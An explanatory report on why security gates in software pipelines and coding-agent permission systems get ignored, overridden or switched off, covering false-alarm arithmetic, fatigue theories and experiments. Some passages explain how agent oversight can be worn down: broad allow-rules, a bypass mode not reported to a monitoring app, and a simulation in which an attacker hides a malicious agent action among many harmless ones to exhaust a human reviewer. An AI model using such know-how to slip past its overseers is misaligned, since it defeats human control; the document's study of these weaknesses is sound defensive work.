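# Why security gates get ignored or switched off: false alarms, repeated approvals and the safety of automated pipelines

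## What security gates are and how they stop working

A security gate is a check that blocks a software change, a release or an AI agent's action until the check passes or a person approves. Software teams place gates at points between a programmer's machine and public release. Makers of coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run commands to carry out programming tasks) place them before the agents' riskier actions. An advisory check looks for the same kinds of problem and reports them, but doesn't block the work.

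A gate protects only while people keep it on and respond to it. Gate fatigue occurs when, after many needless stops, people pay less attention to a gate or become less willing to keep it on. It includes alert fatigue and approval fatigue. Alert fatigue, an idea borrowed from older fields such as medicine, means that people respond less to warnings because most have needed no action. Approval fatigue means that a person who must approve many requests checks them less carefully over time. Habituation is the more general psychological term for a response that weakens because the stimulus keeps repeating. A bypass is any way for work to proceed without the gate's check taking effect. People bypass gates because of fatigue, but also for other reasons, such as a deadline.

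### From a developer's machine to release

A developer who changes the login page of a web application records the change as a commit in Git, the version-control program that most teams use. Git can run programs called hooks at fixed points in this process. According to the Git documentation, a pre-commit hook runs before the commit is created, and Git abandons the commit if the hook ends with an error. The developer can skip this hook with the `--no-verify` option. A post-commit hook is advisory because it runs after the commit is created and cannot affect the outcome.

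She then pushes the commit, sending it to the team's shared copy of the code on a hosting service such as GitHub. GitHub can scan the push for secrets (passwords, access tokens and other credentials in the code) and refuse it. GitHub's *About push protection* describes two versions of this gate. Protection for repositories is off until an administrator enables it, while protection for users is on by default for each personal account and covers pushes to public repositories. When the gate stops a push, GitHub shows the developer up to five of the detected secrets at a time, and she must either remove them or follow a link to the options for letting the push through. The gate does not block a secret for which the repository already has an alert, and if the scan times out, GitHub scans after the push instead.

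To get her commits into the main code, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal that others can inspect and merge. This usually starts continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each code change before anyone merges it. Static analysis, a common step in CI, examines code without running it to find likely faults, such as a database query that an attacker could alter through the login form. A dependency scan checks the application's third-party packages against lists of known vulnerabilities.

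*Automating Static Code Analysis Through CI/CD Pipeline Integration* (Wadhams, Reinhold and Izurieta, 2024) describes the static-analysis part of such a pipeline. A nightly timer or a merge request starts the pipeline, which runs each analysis tool. A script collects the findings, converts them to one format and opens a ticket for each in the team's issue tracker. Up to this point the analysis is only advisory, and Wadhams and colleagues suggest adding a quality gate, which halts the pipeline when the tools find a major vulnerability.

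One scanner can therefore block merges over some findings and only report others. GitHub lets an administrator forbid merging when a required tool finds an alert of a chosen severity, when its scan is still running, or when nobody has set the tool up. The thresholds for security alerts are "None", "Critical", "High or higher", "Medium or higher" and "All". At "High or higher", a medium-severity alert still appears in the list but does not block the merge.

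A person usually has to review the change as well. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a team can require a set number of approving reviews, or approval from the owner of the affected code, before a merge. It can also require automated checks to finish first with a result of successful, neutral or skipped, so a check that never ran can count as passed. Administrators are exempt from all these rules by default, although a team can switch that exemption off.

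The last gate comes just before release to users. According to GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, a team can name up to six people or groups as reviewers for its live environment, and only one of them needs to approve. An optional setting stops the person who started a deployment from approving it. The release job can't access the credentials the team keeps for that environment until a reviewer approves it.

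### A coding-agent session

Agents have security gates too. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026. They found that users approve individual operations at run time in 15 of the systems and configure boundaries, such as permitted directories, in 16, while 14 accept written policies.

Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, is an example of how these fit together. Suppose a user asks it to repair a failing login test in Manual mode, in which the user reviews the agent's actions. The agent reads the test and the source files without asking. Before it edits a file, it displays a permission prompt, which is a request for the user to allow one action. It displays another before it runs the tests. In Anthropic's example, this second prompt includes the description "Run the test suite",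 the command `npm test`, and four possible answers: yes, no, yes and switch to a more automatic mode, or yes and don't ask again for commands that begin with `npm test`.

Answering "don't ask again" creates an allow-rule, which lets a class of agent actions run without a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, permission for a shell command persists for that project, while permission to edit files ends with the session.

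The user can also change how much needs approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a mode that automatically accepts file edits in the working directory, and a plan mode in which the agent proposes its changes before making them. Approving the plan moves the session into whichever mode the user picks, so one approval can replace many later prompts. In auto mode, a second AI model, the classifier, reviews actions in the user's place. It blocks actions such as production deployments and attempts to disable CI checks, but it does not review ordinary edits inside the project. The prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Auto mode is the default on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise sessions start in Manual mode. Another mode, `bypassPermissions`, removes nearly all prompts and safety checks, and Anthropic advises using it only in an isolated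 environment where the agent cannot damage the host machine.

An agent that pushes its finished work to GitHub then meets the gates of the ordinary pipeline, including any required review.

### How a gate loses its effect

People can ignore an advisory check. The alert stays open in a list, which shows that nobody closed it but not whether anybody read it. A gate is harder to ignore because the work can't continue without approval, but a reviewer can approve without reading. The log then records a name, a time and an approval, just as it would after a careful review. The time between request and response is at best a rough clue to how closely anyone looked.

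An override lets one item through without switching the gate off. Some overrides leave no trace, such as a commit made with `--no-verify`, which looks like any other commit. GitHub's push protection for repositories does record overrides. By default, anyone with write access can override it if they give a reason, and GitHub then creates an alert, adds an entry to the audit log and e-mails the people responsible. The alert is closed from the start if the reason is "used in tests" or "false positive", and open if it is "I'll fix it later". An organisation can also require developers to ask a reviewer first, and GitHub's *About bypass requests for push protection* explains that the request records the commit and the time. When only the user-level protection is on, an override creates no alert. For releases, GitHub's *Reviewing deployments* describes a button that starts all waiting jobs despite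 the rules, with a comment field for the explanation.

Suppression lasts longer. A developer adds a note to the code or a settings file that tells a tool to stop reporting a given warning, anywhere from on one line to across the whole project. If the note is in the shared code, version control records who added it and when, but the reason is recorded only if the developer wrote it down. The note stays in force even when the code around it changes.

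A broad allow-rule has a similar effect on an agent's prompts. `Bash(git log *)` permits one harmless family of commands, whereas `Bash(git *)` permits everything Git can do, including deleting work. Rules for programs that launch other programs are wider still. For example, `Bash(devbox run *)` would cover a command that deletes the whole directory. The rule remains visible in a settings file, but nobody decides whether to approve the individual commands that later run under it. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" clicks only widen what the agent may do, and that production systems lack a principled way to narrow it again. Claude Code's auto mode partly remedies this. On entering it, Claude Code drops rules that effectively permit arbitrary code and keeps narrow ones, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

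Teams can also make a gate optional by raising its severity threshold or taking it off the list of required checks. The tool keeps running and sending alerts, which can hide the fact that they no longer block anything. Someone can also remove the gate entirely by deleting the hook, taking the scan out of the pipeline or starting the agent with its prompts off. If the team keeps its pipeline configuration in version control, the history shows both kinds of change. A platform's audit log may show changes to its settings. Deleting a hook on one's own machine leaves no record for colleagues to find. Switching off an agent's prompts can be nearly as hard to notice, since Claude Code does not report `bypassPermissions` to the web app where a user can follow a local session.

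Some of these bypasses are sensible. A developer who overrides a false alarm, or writes a narrow allow-rule for the test suite, may lose no useful protection.

### False alarms, misses and the base rate

Whether an override was sensible depends on how often the check is wrong, which can mean several things. In a hypothetical example, a check examines 1,000 changes, 10 of which are harmful.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
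|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful changes | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless changes | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of checked items that are harmful (here 10 in 1,000, or 1%). The miss rate is the share of harmful items that the check lets through (2 in 10, or 20%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check flags (99 in 990, or 10%). The false-alert share is the share of alerts that are false (99 in 107, or about 93%).

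The same check can thus have a false-positive rate of 10% and be wrong in nine alerts out of ten. If *b* is the base rate, *f* the false-positive rate and *m* the miss rate, then

false-alert share = *f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *m*)*b*].

Harmless changes are so numerous that false alerts on even a small fraction of them outnumber the few real catches. If the base rate were 10%, the same check's false-alert share would drop to about 53%. At the original 1%, the false-positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.8% for half of the alerts to be real.

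Many software studies say "false-positive rate" when they mean the false-alert share, so readers need to check the denominator of any figure with that name. Anthropic's account of auto mode uses the term as defined here, for the fraction of benign actions that the classifier blocks. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) appears to use it for the false-alert share. GitHub wrote that the gate blocks only secrets with low false-positive rates, so a blocked commit is worth investigating. That conclusion follows from a low false-alert share, which a low false-positive rate alone does not guarantee, as the table shows.

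Calling an alert "false" also involves a judgement. A scanner that finds a string in a real password format in a test file has matched its pattern correctly, but the developer may have nothing to fix. GitHub lists "used in tests" and "false positive" as separate reasons for an override, so a study that combines them will report more false alerts than one that separates them, even with the same data.

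### Re-approval

Some needless stops come from re-approval rather than false alarms. Re-approval means that someone must approve something again because time has passed, it has changed, or the system has no record of the earlier approval.

Suppose a colleague approves the login change and the developer then corrects a misspelt comment. If the team has chosen to dismiss stale approvals, GitHub cancels the approval and blocks the merge until someone approves again. The approval can lapse even when the developer has added nothing, because the point where her branch diverged from the main branch has shifted. According to GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), approvals survive most such shifts when they introduce no new changes. Without the dismissal rule, a developer could alter code after the review, and an attacker could slip in dangerous code just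 before the merge, according to *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* from OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation. GitHub offers a milder setting that keeps earlier approvals as long as someone other than the last contributor approves the latest version, but considers dismissal safer against that kind of attack.

With an agent, approval prompts often repeat because the wording of a command changes. A user who has allowed `npm test` will see a new prompt if the agent runs the same tests through `npx jest`, because the rule matches the command's text. Saved rules don't help with some commands. Claude Code asks every time before it runs `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`, which deletes temporary files, because it treats the asterisk in a saved rule as a wildcard and doesn't let wildcard rules approve this kind of deletion. The user can keep answering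 the prompt or write a hook that answers it automatically.

### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can explain why and when needless stops might wear down attention, but not how large the effect is. Experiments can measure it better, because researchers who randomly assign people to frequent or rare false alarms can attribute the difference in behaviour to the alarms. However, the participants seldom have a release to ship or a job at stake. Records from repositories, pipelines and agents capture a large amount of real work, but they miss bypasses that leave no trace and rarely include the motive. Researchers can ask about motive in interviews and surveys, though the answers depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

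Incident reports can show that a bypass preceded real damage, but they omit the times the same bypass did no harm, so they cannot show how often bypasses lead to damage. Trials of redesigned gates provide the most direct evidence for what a team should do. If a new design halves the number of stops, the researchers still need to count the harmful changes that now get through.

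## Theories of why people ignore or disable checks

### Rare harm and frequent checks

Suppose a security gate checks 10,000 changes, 20 of them harmful, and catches 90% of the harmful ones. If its false-positive rate is 5%, it stops 18 harmful changes and 499 of the 9,980 harmless ones, so only 3.5% of the changes it stops are harmful. If the rate is 0.4%, which Anthropic has reported for auto mode in Claude Code, it stops about 40 harmless changes, and 31% of the changes it stops are harmful.

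The gate catches the same 18 changes at either false-alarm rate, but engineers would experience it very differently. An engineer who merges 250 changes a year would be wrongly stopped 12 or 13 times a year at the higher rate and once at the lower. At either rate, she would be correctly stopped about once every two years.

Small rates also add up when a gate checks many actions, as it does with a coding agent. If each harmless action has a probability *f* of a false stop, and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false stop in *n* actions is

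1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a check wrongly stops 0.4% of actions, a session of 200 checked actions has a 55% chance of at least one false stop. At a rate of 5%, the chance passes 50% after 14 actions.

A classifier that misjudges a command once will probably misjudge it again, so its errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The average stays at 0.8 false stops per 200 actions, but the false stops cluster. If they came in runs of eight, only about one session in ten would have any, and the user in that session would get all eight.

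### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1940s, distinguishes a check's sensitivity from its threshold, both of which determine how often the check is wrong. For example, a scanner might give every change a danger score, with harmful changes scoring higher on average than harmless ones but the two groups overlapping. The scanner's sensitivity, written *d*′, is the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations. Its threshold is the score above which it stops a change. Better analysis raises the sensitivity, whereas anyone with access to the settings can move the threshold.

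If the scores for harmful and harmless changes follow bell curves of the same width, the gate that catches 90% of harmful changes at a 5% false-positive rate has a *d*′ of about 2.9. Catching 90% at a 0.4% false-positive rate requires a *d*′ of about 3.9, so the company would need a better scanner. If it keeps the old scanner and only raises the threshold to reach that rate, detection drops to about 61%, and the gate catches 12 of the 20 harmful changes instead of 18.

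The best threshold depends on the base rate and on what the two kinds of error cost. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, give the standard formula. If *b* is the base rate, and correct decisions cost nothing, it is

β\* = [(1 − *b*) / *b*] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss].

β\* is a likelihood ratio. The gate should stop a change only if the change's score is at least β\* times as likely for a harmful change as for a harmless one. With 20 harmful changes in 10,000, the first factor is 499. For the old scanner, the 5% setting is best if a miss is about 290 times as bad as a false stop, and the 0.4% setting is best if a miss is about 15 times as bad. Two people who agree on how good a scanner is can therefore want different thresholds, because a miss would be worse for one than for the other.

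*Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" in almost all safety-related workplaces, in which designers set alarm thresholds very low to miss as little as possible, and most of the resulting alarms are false.

An engineer who looks at a stopped change has her own information, so she acts as a second detector. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best that a person and an automated aid could achieve together. When each had a sensitivity of 1, the pair reached about 1.3. When the aid's sensitivity was 2 and the person's was still 1, the pair reached only about 2.06, so the person added almost nothing. Someone who trusts a very accurate aid too little can even make the result worse than the aid would achieve alone. Distrusting a poor aid does little harm, since the person falls back on her own judgement. The danger of ignoring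 a check therefore depends on how much better the check is than the people who ignore it.

Meyer and Kuchar assume that the person and the whole system have the same costs and benefits. An engineer's costs and benefits often differ from her employer's, as the economic theories below explain.

### Crying wolf

The formula for the best threshold assumes a check's reliability is known, but engineers mostly learn it from experience. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Breznitz studied what he called the false alarm effect, the idea that a false alarm damages the warning system's credibility, so people respond less to the next warning. *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) applies this idea to natural hazards, where warnings with a high share of false alarms become less effective over time at getting people to act in advance.

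If a gate's credibility depends on experience, two engineers behind the same gate can judge it differently. At a false-positive rate of 5%, about 70% of the engineers in the example would see ten false stops before their first real one. At 0.4%, only about 2% would. An engineer who has seen ten false stops and no real ones has good reason to expect the next to be false too. Once she starts overriding stops without looking, she would learn that one had been real only if the change caused visible damage and somebody traced it back to her override.

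The timing of alarms and the explanations that follow them may also affect whether people respond. Breznitz gave separate chapters to the pacing of warnings and to attempts to restore credibility by explaining why false alarms happened. A team that tells its engineers why a scan raised a false alarm, and what it has fixed, might regain some of their attention even before the false-positive rate improves.

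If habituation is the cause, repetition alone dulls attention, so 50 correct warnings that look the same could dull it about as much as 50 false ones. If people instead ignore warnings because they no longer trust them, correct warnings should preserve attention or even restore it.

People also differ in how they act on their beliefs about a check. A rational person who cannot investigate alarms should act on every one if enough of them are real to justify the effort, and otherwise ignore them all. *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) contrasts this with probability matching, in which people act on about the same share of alarms as they believe to be real. Matching works badly for a gate. If 31% of stops are real and an engineer heeds 31% of them without being able to tell which are real, she lets through 69% of the harmful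 changes that the gate caught.

### Acting on an alarm and trusting silence

A check affects people even when it finds nothing. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, Meyer distinguishes compliance, which is how people respond when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which is how they behave when it doesn't. Douer and Meyer (2019) explain in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* that a person who relies on an alarm system turns to other tasks and expects it to report any problem. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* points out that both terms describe behaviour without assuming that trust causes it.

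An engineer can therefore have low compliance and high reliance at the same time. She overrides most of the scanner's stops, yet reads a colleague's change less carefully when the scan has passed. Her reliance is understandable, because only two of the 9,483 changes that the 5% gate lets through in the example are harmful. But 99.8% of changes were harmless before the scanner ran, so most of that safety comes from the low base rate of harmful changes.

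Reliance makes some bypasses worse. If someone deletes the scan from the pipeline, or the platform counts a skipped check as passed, reviewers may still take the absence of warnings as a sign that the code is safe. They might have checked the code more carefully if they had known that the scan hadn't run.

According to Manzey and colleagues, Meyer argues that compliance (responding to alarms) and reliance (assuming all is well when there is no alarm) are independent, with false alarms mainly reducing compliance and misses mainly reducing reliance. But they note that false alarms reduced both in some experiments. If so, a scanner that raises many false alarms might at least keep reviewers reading the code themselves.

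### Rational rejection

Explanations based on attention or credibility treat ignored warnings as a failure of some kind. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argued that ignoring them can be perfectly rational. Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, looked at the advice that computer users receive about passwords, fraudulent web addresses and certificate errors, which are browser warnings that a site's proof of identity is invalid. He proposed that a piece of advice is worth following only if

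ΔCost < Δ*p* × *H*,

where ΔCost is the extra effort, Δ*p* is the reduction in the chance of becoming a victim, and *H* is the harm to a victim.

Every user has to spend effort on security every day, but only a few are harmed by an attack. In one of Herley's examples, an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim loses ten hours. Even advice that prevented every attack would waste more time than it saved if it took each user more than 0.98 seconds a day. Security experts tend to describe the worst case, but users respond to the average. For phishing, which by Herley's estimate caught 0.37% of users a year, the worst case is about 270 times the average. Phishing victims also bore little of the financial loss, because banks usually refunded them.

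Herley's most extreme case was certificate errors. He found no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm, and concluded that their false-alert share (the percentage that are false positives) was about 100%. He didn't infer that browsers could do without certificates, noting that attackers almost never used invalid ones because they preferred having no certificate to setting off the warning. A check can therefore deter attacks even if all its alarms are false. Similarly, developers may learn from a secret scanner to keep passwords out of their code, in which case the number of passwords it catches would understate its value.

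Herley admitted that security researchers had little data on how often most attacks succeed, so the benefit side of his inequality is hard to estimate. The inequality also uses averages, but a company that could lose its whole business in one breach may reasonably pay more than the average loss to prevent it.

### The engineer's choice and the organisation's

Herley's reasoning carries over to a gate, with one difference. Advice costs effort every day, but apart from the time a scan takes, a gate costs effort only when it stops something. Let *c* be the engineer's cost of handling a stop properly, *q* the probability that the stop is real, and *L*ₑ the loss that would fall on her personally if a harmful change went through. If handling a real stop always prevents the harm, and an override is free, she gains from handling it when

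*c* < *q* × *L*ₑ.

Suppose she needs 30 minutes to investigate a stop and eight hours to repair the damage from a harmful release. With a 5% false-positive rate, 3.5% of stops are real, so overriding one leads to about 17 minutes of repair work on average, which is less than investigating would take. With a 0.4% rate, 31% of stops are real, the average rises to about two and a half hours, and investigating becomes the better choice. The two choices take the same time on average when 6.25% of stops are real.

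The organisation's version is *C*ₒ < *q* × *L*ₒ, where *C*ₒ includes her paid time and the cost of the delay, and *L*ₒ includes repair work by other teams, lost customers and fines. If a harmful release costs the organisation the equivalent of 400 working hours, overriding a stop at the 5% rate carries an expected loss of about 14 hours. The organisation wants her to investigate even though she would rather not. *"Comply or Die" Is Dead* (Kirlappos, Beautement and Sasse, 2013) describes employees as "principal agents", a term from the economics of situations where one party acts for another but has its own interests. It criticises organisations that still manage such employees with prohibitions and sanctions.

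A sanction deters engineers by penalising the override itself, and requiring an explanation is a milder deterrent. Either can make them too cautious. An engineer who fears dismissal over a single incident may hold up a release for days over an alarm that is almost certainly false, while her employer pays for the delay. The organisation's inequality may also omit losses to people outside it, such as customers whose data leaks.

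The engineer usually knows something about the change, so *q* varies from stop to stop. If she has just corrected a spelling mistake in a comment, the chance that a stop is real may be far below 3.5%, and overriding may be the better choice under both inequalities.

Switching the gate off is a different decision, because it settles many future stops at once. At the 5% rate, each stop that she handles properly takes about 13 minutes more than it saves her. She meets about 13 stops a year, so she loses nearly three hours. If writing a broad suppression rule takes her ten minutes, she recovers that time at the first stop. People who meet more stops gain more from a permanent bypass, even if they mind each one no more than anyone else does.

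### The compliance budget

These inequalities cover one gate at a time, but an engineer also has to deal with password changes, login codes, access requests and security training. For *The Compliance Budget*, Beautement, Sasse and Wonham (2008) asked 17 employees of two large companies why they did or didn't follow security policies. (Compliance here means following company policy, whereas Meyer uses it for a response to an alarm.) Beautement and colleagues concluded that employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits of complying, both experienced and expected, and that their willingness to make the effort is limited. They said an organisation should manage this willingness like a financial budget.

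*Designing for the Human Element in Security*, a set of slides on the research, adds that the burden employees perceive matters more than the measurable burden, and that the perceived burden builds up across tasks. A five-minute interruption just before a deadline may therefore use up more goodwill than a quiet half-hour of training.

Herley describes the consequence as an exhausted effort budget, in which people who have reached their limit can accept a new demand only by dropping an old one. People may therefore start ignoring or overriding a gate that is no worse than before. For example, engineers may start overriding a code scanner after their company adds a second login step, and the scanner's records would contain no explanation. A security team that looks only at the scanner could spend months improving its accuracy when removing the login step would have helped more.

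Seventeen interviews are enough to suggest such a mechanism, but they can't establish how large the budget is, how quickly it recovers or whether all tasks draw on the same one.

### Effective protection

A gate prevents harm only if it flags the harmful change and nobody then bypasses it. If *m* is the miss rate and *u* is the share of harmful flagged changes that get through by a bypass, then

effective protection = (1 − *m*)(1 − *u*).

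For example, if a strict gate detects 95% of harmful changes but users bypass 60% of its stops, it prevents 38% of the harm (0.95 × 0.40). A more lenient gate that detects 70% of harmful changes, and whose users bypass 5% of its stops, prevents 66.5% (0.70 × 0.95). The strict gate would prevent more harm than the lenient one only if users bypassed fewer than 30% of its stops.

The same formula can be used to decide when to raise a threshold. For the scanner described earlier, lowering the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.4% also lowers detection from 90% to 61%. If people would bypass 5% of stops after the change, the higher threshold gives more protection only if they were bypassing more than about 36% before, so a team that already handles nearly all its stops would lose protection.

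These examples assume that people bypass real stops as often as false alarms. Engineers who can recognise false alarms will bypass real stops less often. If they bypass 60% of the strict gate's stops overall but only 10% of the real ones, it prevents 85.5% of the harm, compared with 66.5% for the lenient gate. People may also bypass real stops more often. A large change written in a hurry may be more likely both to contain a flaw and to go through on an override, and an attacker with a stolen account will override whatever he can. If people bypass 5% of the lenient gate's stops overall but 40% of the real ones, its protection falls from 66.5% to 42%.

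A team therefore needs to know the bypass rate among harmful changes, which is hard to measure because harmful changes are rare and some are never discovered. Override logs also leave out approvals that people give without reading, so a gate with a very low recorded bypass rate may still offer little protection.

### Attention as a limited budget

In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), the independent researcher Emre Turan models inattentive approval by simulating a guard that scores each action of a coding agent for risk, allows those below a threshold and escalates the rest to a human reviewer. In the simulation, the reviewer catches every dangerous action until the number of reviews reaches a capacity *C*. Reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions at the 45th review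 and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

Turan ran the model on 125 hand-labelled actions. The safest guard escalated some actions but not all, because escalating too few lets dangerous actions past the guard and escalating too many wears out the reviewer. With a capacity of 25, the safest guard escalated 64% of actions, and 42% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 57% when the guard escalated everything. With a capacity of 50, the safest guard escalated 72% of actions, and 22% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 39% under full escalation.

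An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. When the simulated guard escalated 88% of routine actions, adding 50 such actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When the guard escalated only 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100.

Turan makes clear that this is a simulation with an assumed fatigue curve, and credits earlier work with the underlying ideas. Because the model assumes that reliability falls with load, it is unsurprising that escalating everything can do worse than escalating less. The model also has no term for rest, so breaks do not restore the reviewer's reliability. The best escalation rates depend on the test set, in which Turan labelled 83 of the 125 actions as needing approval or blocking. A rate of 64% is therefore a poor guide to an ordinary session, in which almost every action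 is harmless.

### Where the predictions differ

All these theories predict that people will respond better to a gate with fewer false stops, so that result alone cannot show which theory is right. Their predictions differ when something other than the number of false stops changes.

| Explanation | Change that should improve the response, with the false-alert share held constant | Result that would count against it |
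|---|---|---|
| Signal detection | Making a miss more costly to the person who decides | People respond the same way whatever a miss costs them |
| Cry wolf | Explaining past false alarms convincingly | Attention falls as quickly after true alarms as after false ones |
| Habituation | Changing how the warning looks | A new design makes no difference |
| Engineer's cost and benefit | Making a stop quicker to handle | Bypass stays the same when handling time falls |
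| Compliance budget | Removing an unrelated security task | Other tasks have no effect on bypass |
| Attention budget | Sending fewer requests to each reviewer | The hundredth request gets as careful a reading as the fifth |

The theories also make different predictions about repeated approvals. Suppose a reviewer has to approve 100 requests in a day, all concerning real risks. The attention-budget model predicts careless approvals by the end of the day, and so does habituation if the requests look alike. The cry-wolf theory predicts no such decline, because none of the requests was a false alarm. If the cry-wolf theory is right, a more accurate gate would be enough to keep people's attention, but if the attention-budget model is right, the number of requests would also have to be capped.

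## Experiments on warnings and alarms

### False alarms

Psychologists usually study false alarms by giving people a demanding task and an alarm that occasionally interrupts it. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had 138 undergraduates work on a difficult hand-eye task while cockpit alarms sounded. The share of true alarms was 25%, 50% or 75%. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to that share, and the other 10% or so responded to all the alarms or none.

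Manzey and colleagues found a less tidy pattern when they looked at individuals. Their 56 students filled chemical orders by mental arithmetic in a simulated plant while an alarm system checked for faulty containers. The system always flagged 80% of the faulty containers and 40% of the good ones. The researchers changed only how many containers were faulty, which produced five groups whose alarms were true 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time. By the second half of the session, the 10% group answered about 16% of its alarms, while the 70% and 90% groups answered nearly all of theirs.

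Individual students behaved very differently, even though those averages look like matching. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true no more than half the time, 16 ignored over 90% of the alarms, 16 answered some, and three answered nearly all. A company's records could mislead in the same way. If they show that engineers override half of a gate's stops, each engineer may be overriding half of their own stops, or half the engineers may be overriding all of theirs.

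The students in this experiment could not check whether an alarm was true, so it was rational to ignore alarms that were mostly false. In a second experiment, 80 new students could open a menu and inspect the flagged container, which took about eight seconds away from the arithmetic. These students rarely ignored alarms. Even in the group where only 10% of alarms were true, they checked most of them, and 98% of their decisions about alarms were correct. Checking reduced the number of orders they completed in the other task. The three groups with the least reliable alarms completed about 61 orders on average, compared with 75 in the first experiment.

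Manzey and colleagues then lengthened the check to about 14 seconds, and still only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of their alarms. Adding another task did make a difference, so workload seems to matter more than the effort of a single check, at least when the check is this short. An engineer might need half an hour to trace a scanner's finding through unfamiliar code. Still, these results favour a gate that shows its evidence beside the alarm over one that shows only a verdict.

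### False alarms compared with misses

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, compared the damage from false alarms and misses. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures, which occurred in half of the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. The other two groups had alarms that were wrong in 32 of 80 trials, with only false alarms in one group and only misses in the other. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

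The group with false alarms did worst. When the alarm correctly announced a failure, they took 1.7 seconds to respond, compared with 0.4 seconds for the group with a perfect alarm and 0.9 seconds for the group with no alarm. They also told failures from normal readings less accurately than the group with no alarm (a *d*′ of 2.0 against 3.0). They were still listening to the alarm, since they agreed with 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones. They seem to have checked the gauge before answering, which slowed them down without making them accurate.

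False alarms also changed what people did when the alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues measured joystick performance at the start of each trial, before any failure or alarm. The average tracking error was 243 in the group with false alarms and between 98 and 131 in the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm, probably because people who had experienced false alarms were glancing at the gauge even when nothing had sounded. This supports the idea that false alarms can reduce reliance (trust in silence) as well as compliance (response to an alarm). It is weak support for using a noisy scanner to keep reviewers alert, because the group that watched the gauge more was also the worst at reading it. Manzey and colleagues did not find this loss of reliance in their first experiment, where silence was dependable and students trusted it however many false alarms they had heard.

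The group whose alarm missed some failures detected failures about as well as the group without an alarm, and Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm than misses. That conclusion depends on how easily people can find what the alarm missed. The gauge was on the screen throughout, and when the alarm missed a failure, the students also missed it in only 5% of trials. A code reviewer is much less likely to spot a vulnerability that the scanner missed, so misses may do far more harm at a security gate than they did in the laboratory.

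### Air traffic control

In Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm group, 44% of the alarms that the students heard were false. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts, which warn air traffic controllers that two aircraft may come too close. They classed a similar proportion, 47%, as false. Unlike the students, controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not respond to fewer of the true ones or respond later. Aircraft lost their required separation no more often at those facilities.

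The controllers were already watching the aircraft and often acted before the alert sounded, so the alert mostly repeated what they knew, and they could easily recognise a false one. An engineer whose release stops because of a flaw in a third-party package usually has no such independent view. The study also compared facilities rather than randomly assigned groups, and facilities with many false alerts may differ in traffic or staffing.

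A false-alert rate of 47% is not especially high. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at American en-route centres were nuisances. They based this partly on whether and when controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could have counted as a nuisance. In *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African system over 11 months and judged 313 of them false. Nearly every alert from many security tools is also false, so the absence of a cry-wolf effect at 47% is weak evidence about work with those tools.

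### Repetition

In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues tested habituation by repeatedly showing people the same security dialogs in a brain scanner. Weinberger and Felt report in *A Week to Remember* (2016) that visual processing of a dialog fell after one exposure and had dropped a long way after thirteen. They cite this as evidence of the false alarm effect. It fits habituation better, because the response fell with repeated viewing, and people viewing a dialog in a scanner do not learn whether its warning was true.

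*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), a later and longer study by the same research group (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues), combined brain imaging with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell during each day and partly recovered overnight, but declined over the week as a whole. Warnings that changed their appearance (the "polymorphic" warnings of the earlier title) held attention better. In a three-week field experiment on phones, people heeded permission warnings less and less as they installed apps, but the decline was much smaller for those whose warnings kept changing.

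The cry-wolf theory doesn't explain why attention recovers overnight, because someone who has learned that a scanner is usually wrong still knows it the next morning. Habituation can explain the recovery, and so can an attention budget that refills with rest. The benefit of changing a warning's appearance points to habituation in particular, because the change affects neither the warning's accuracy nor the number of warnings a person must deal with.

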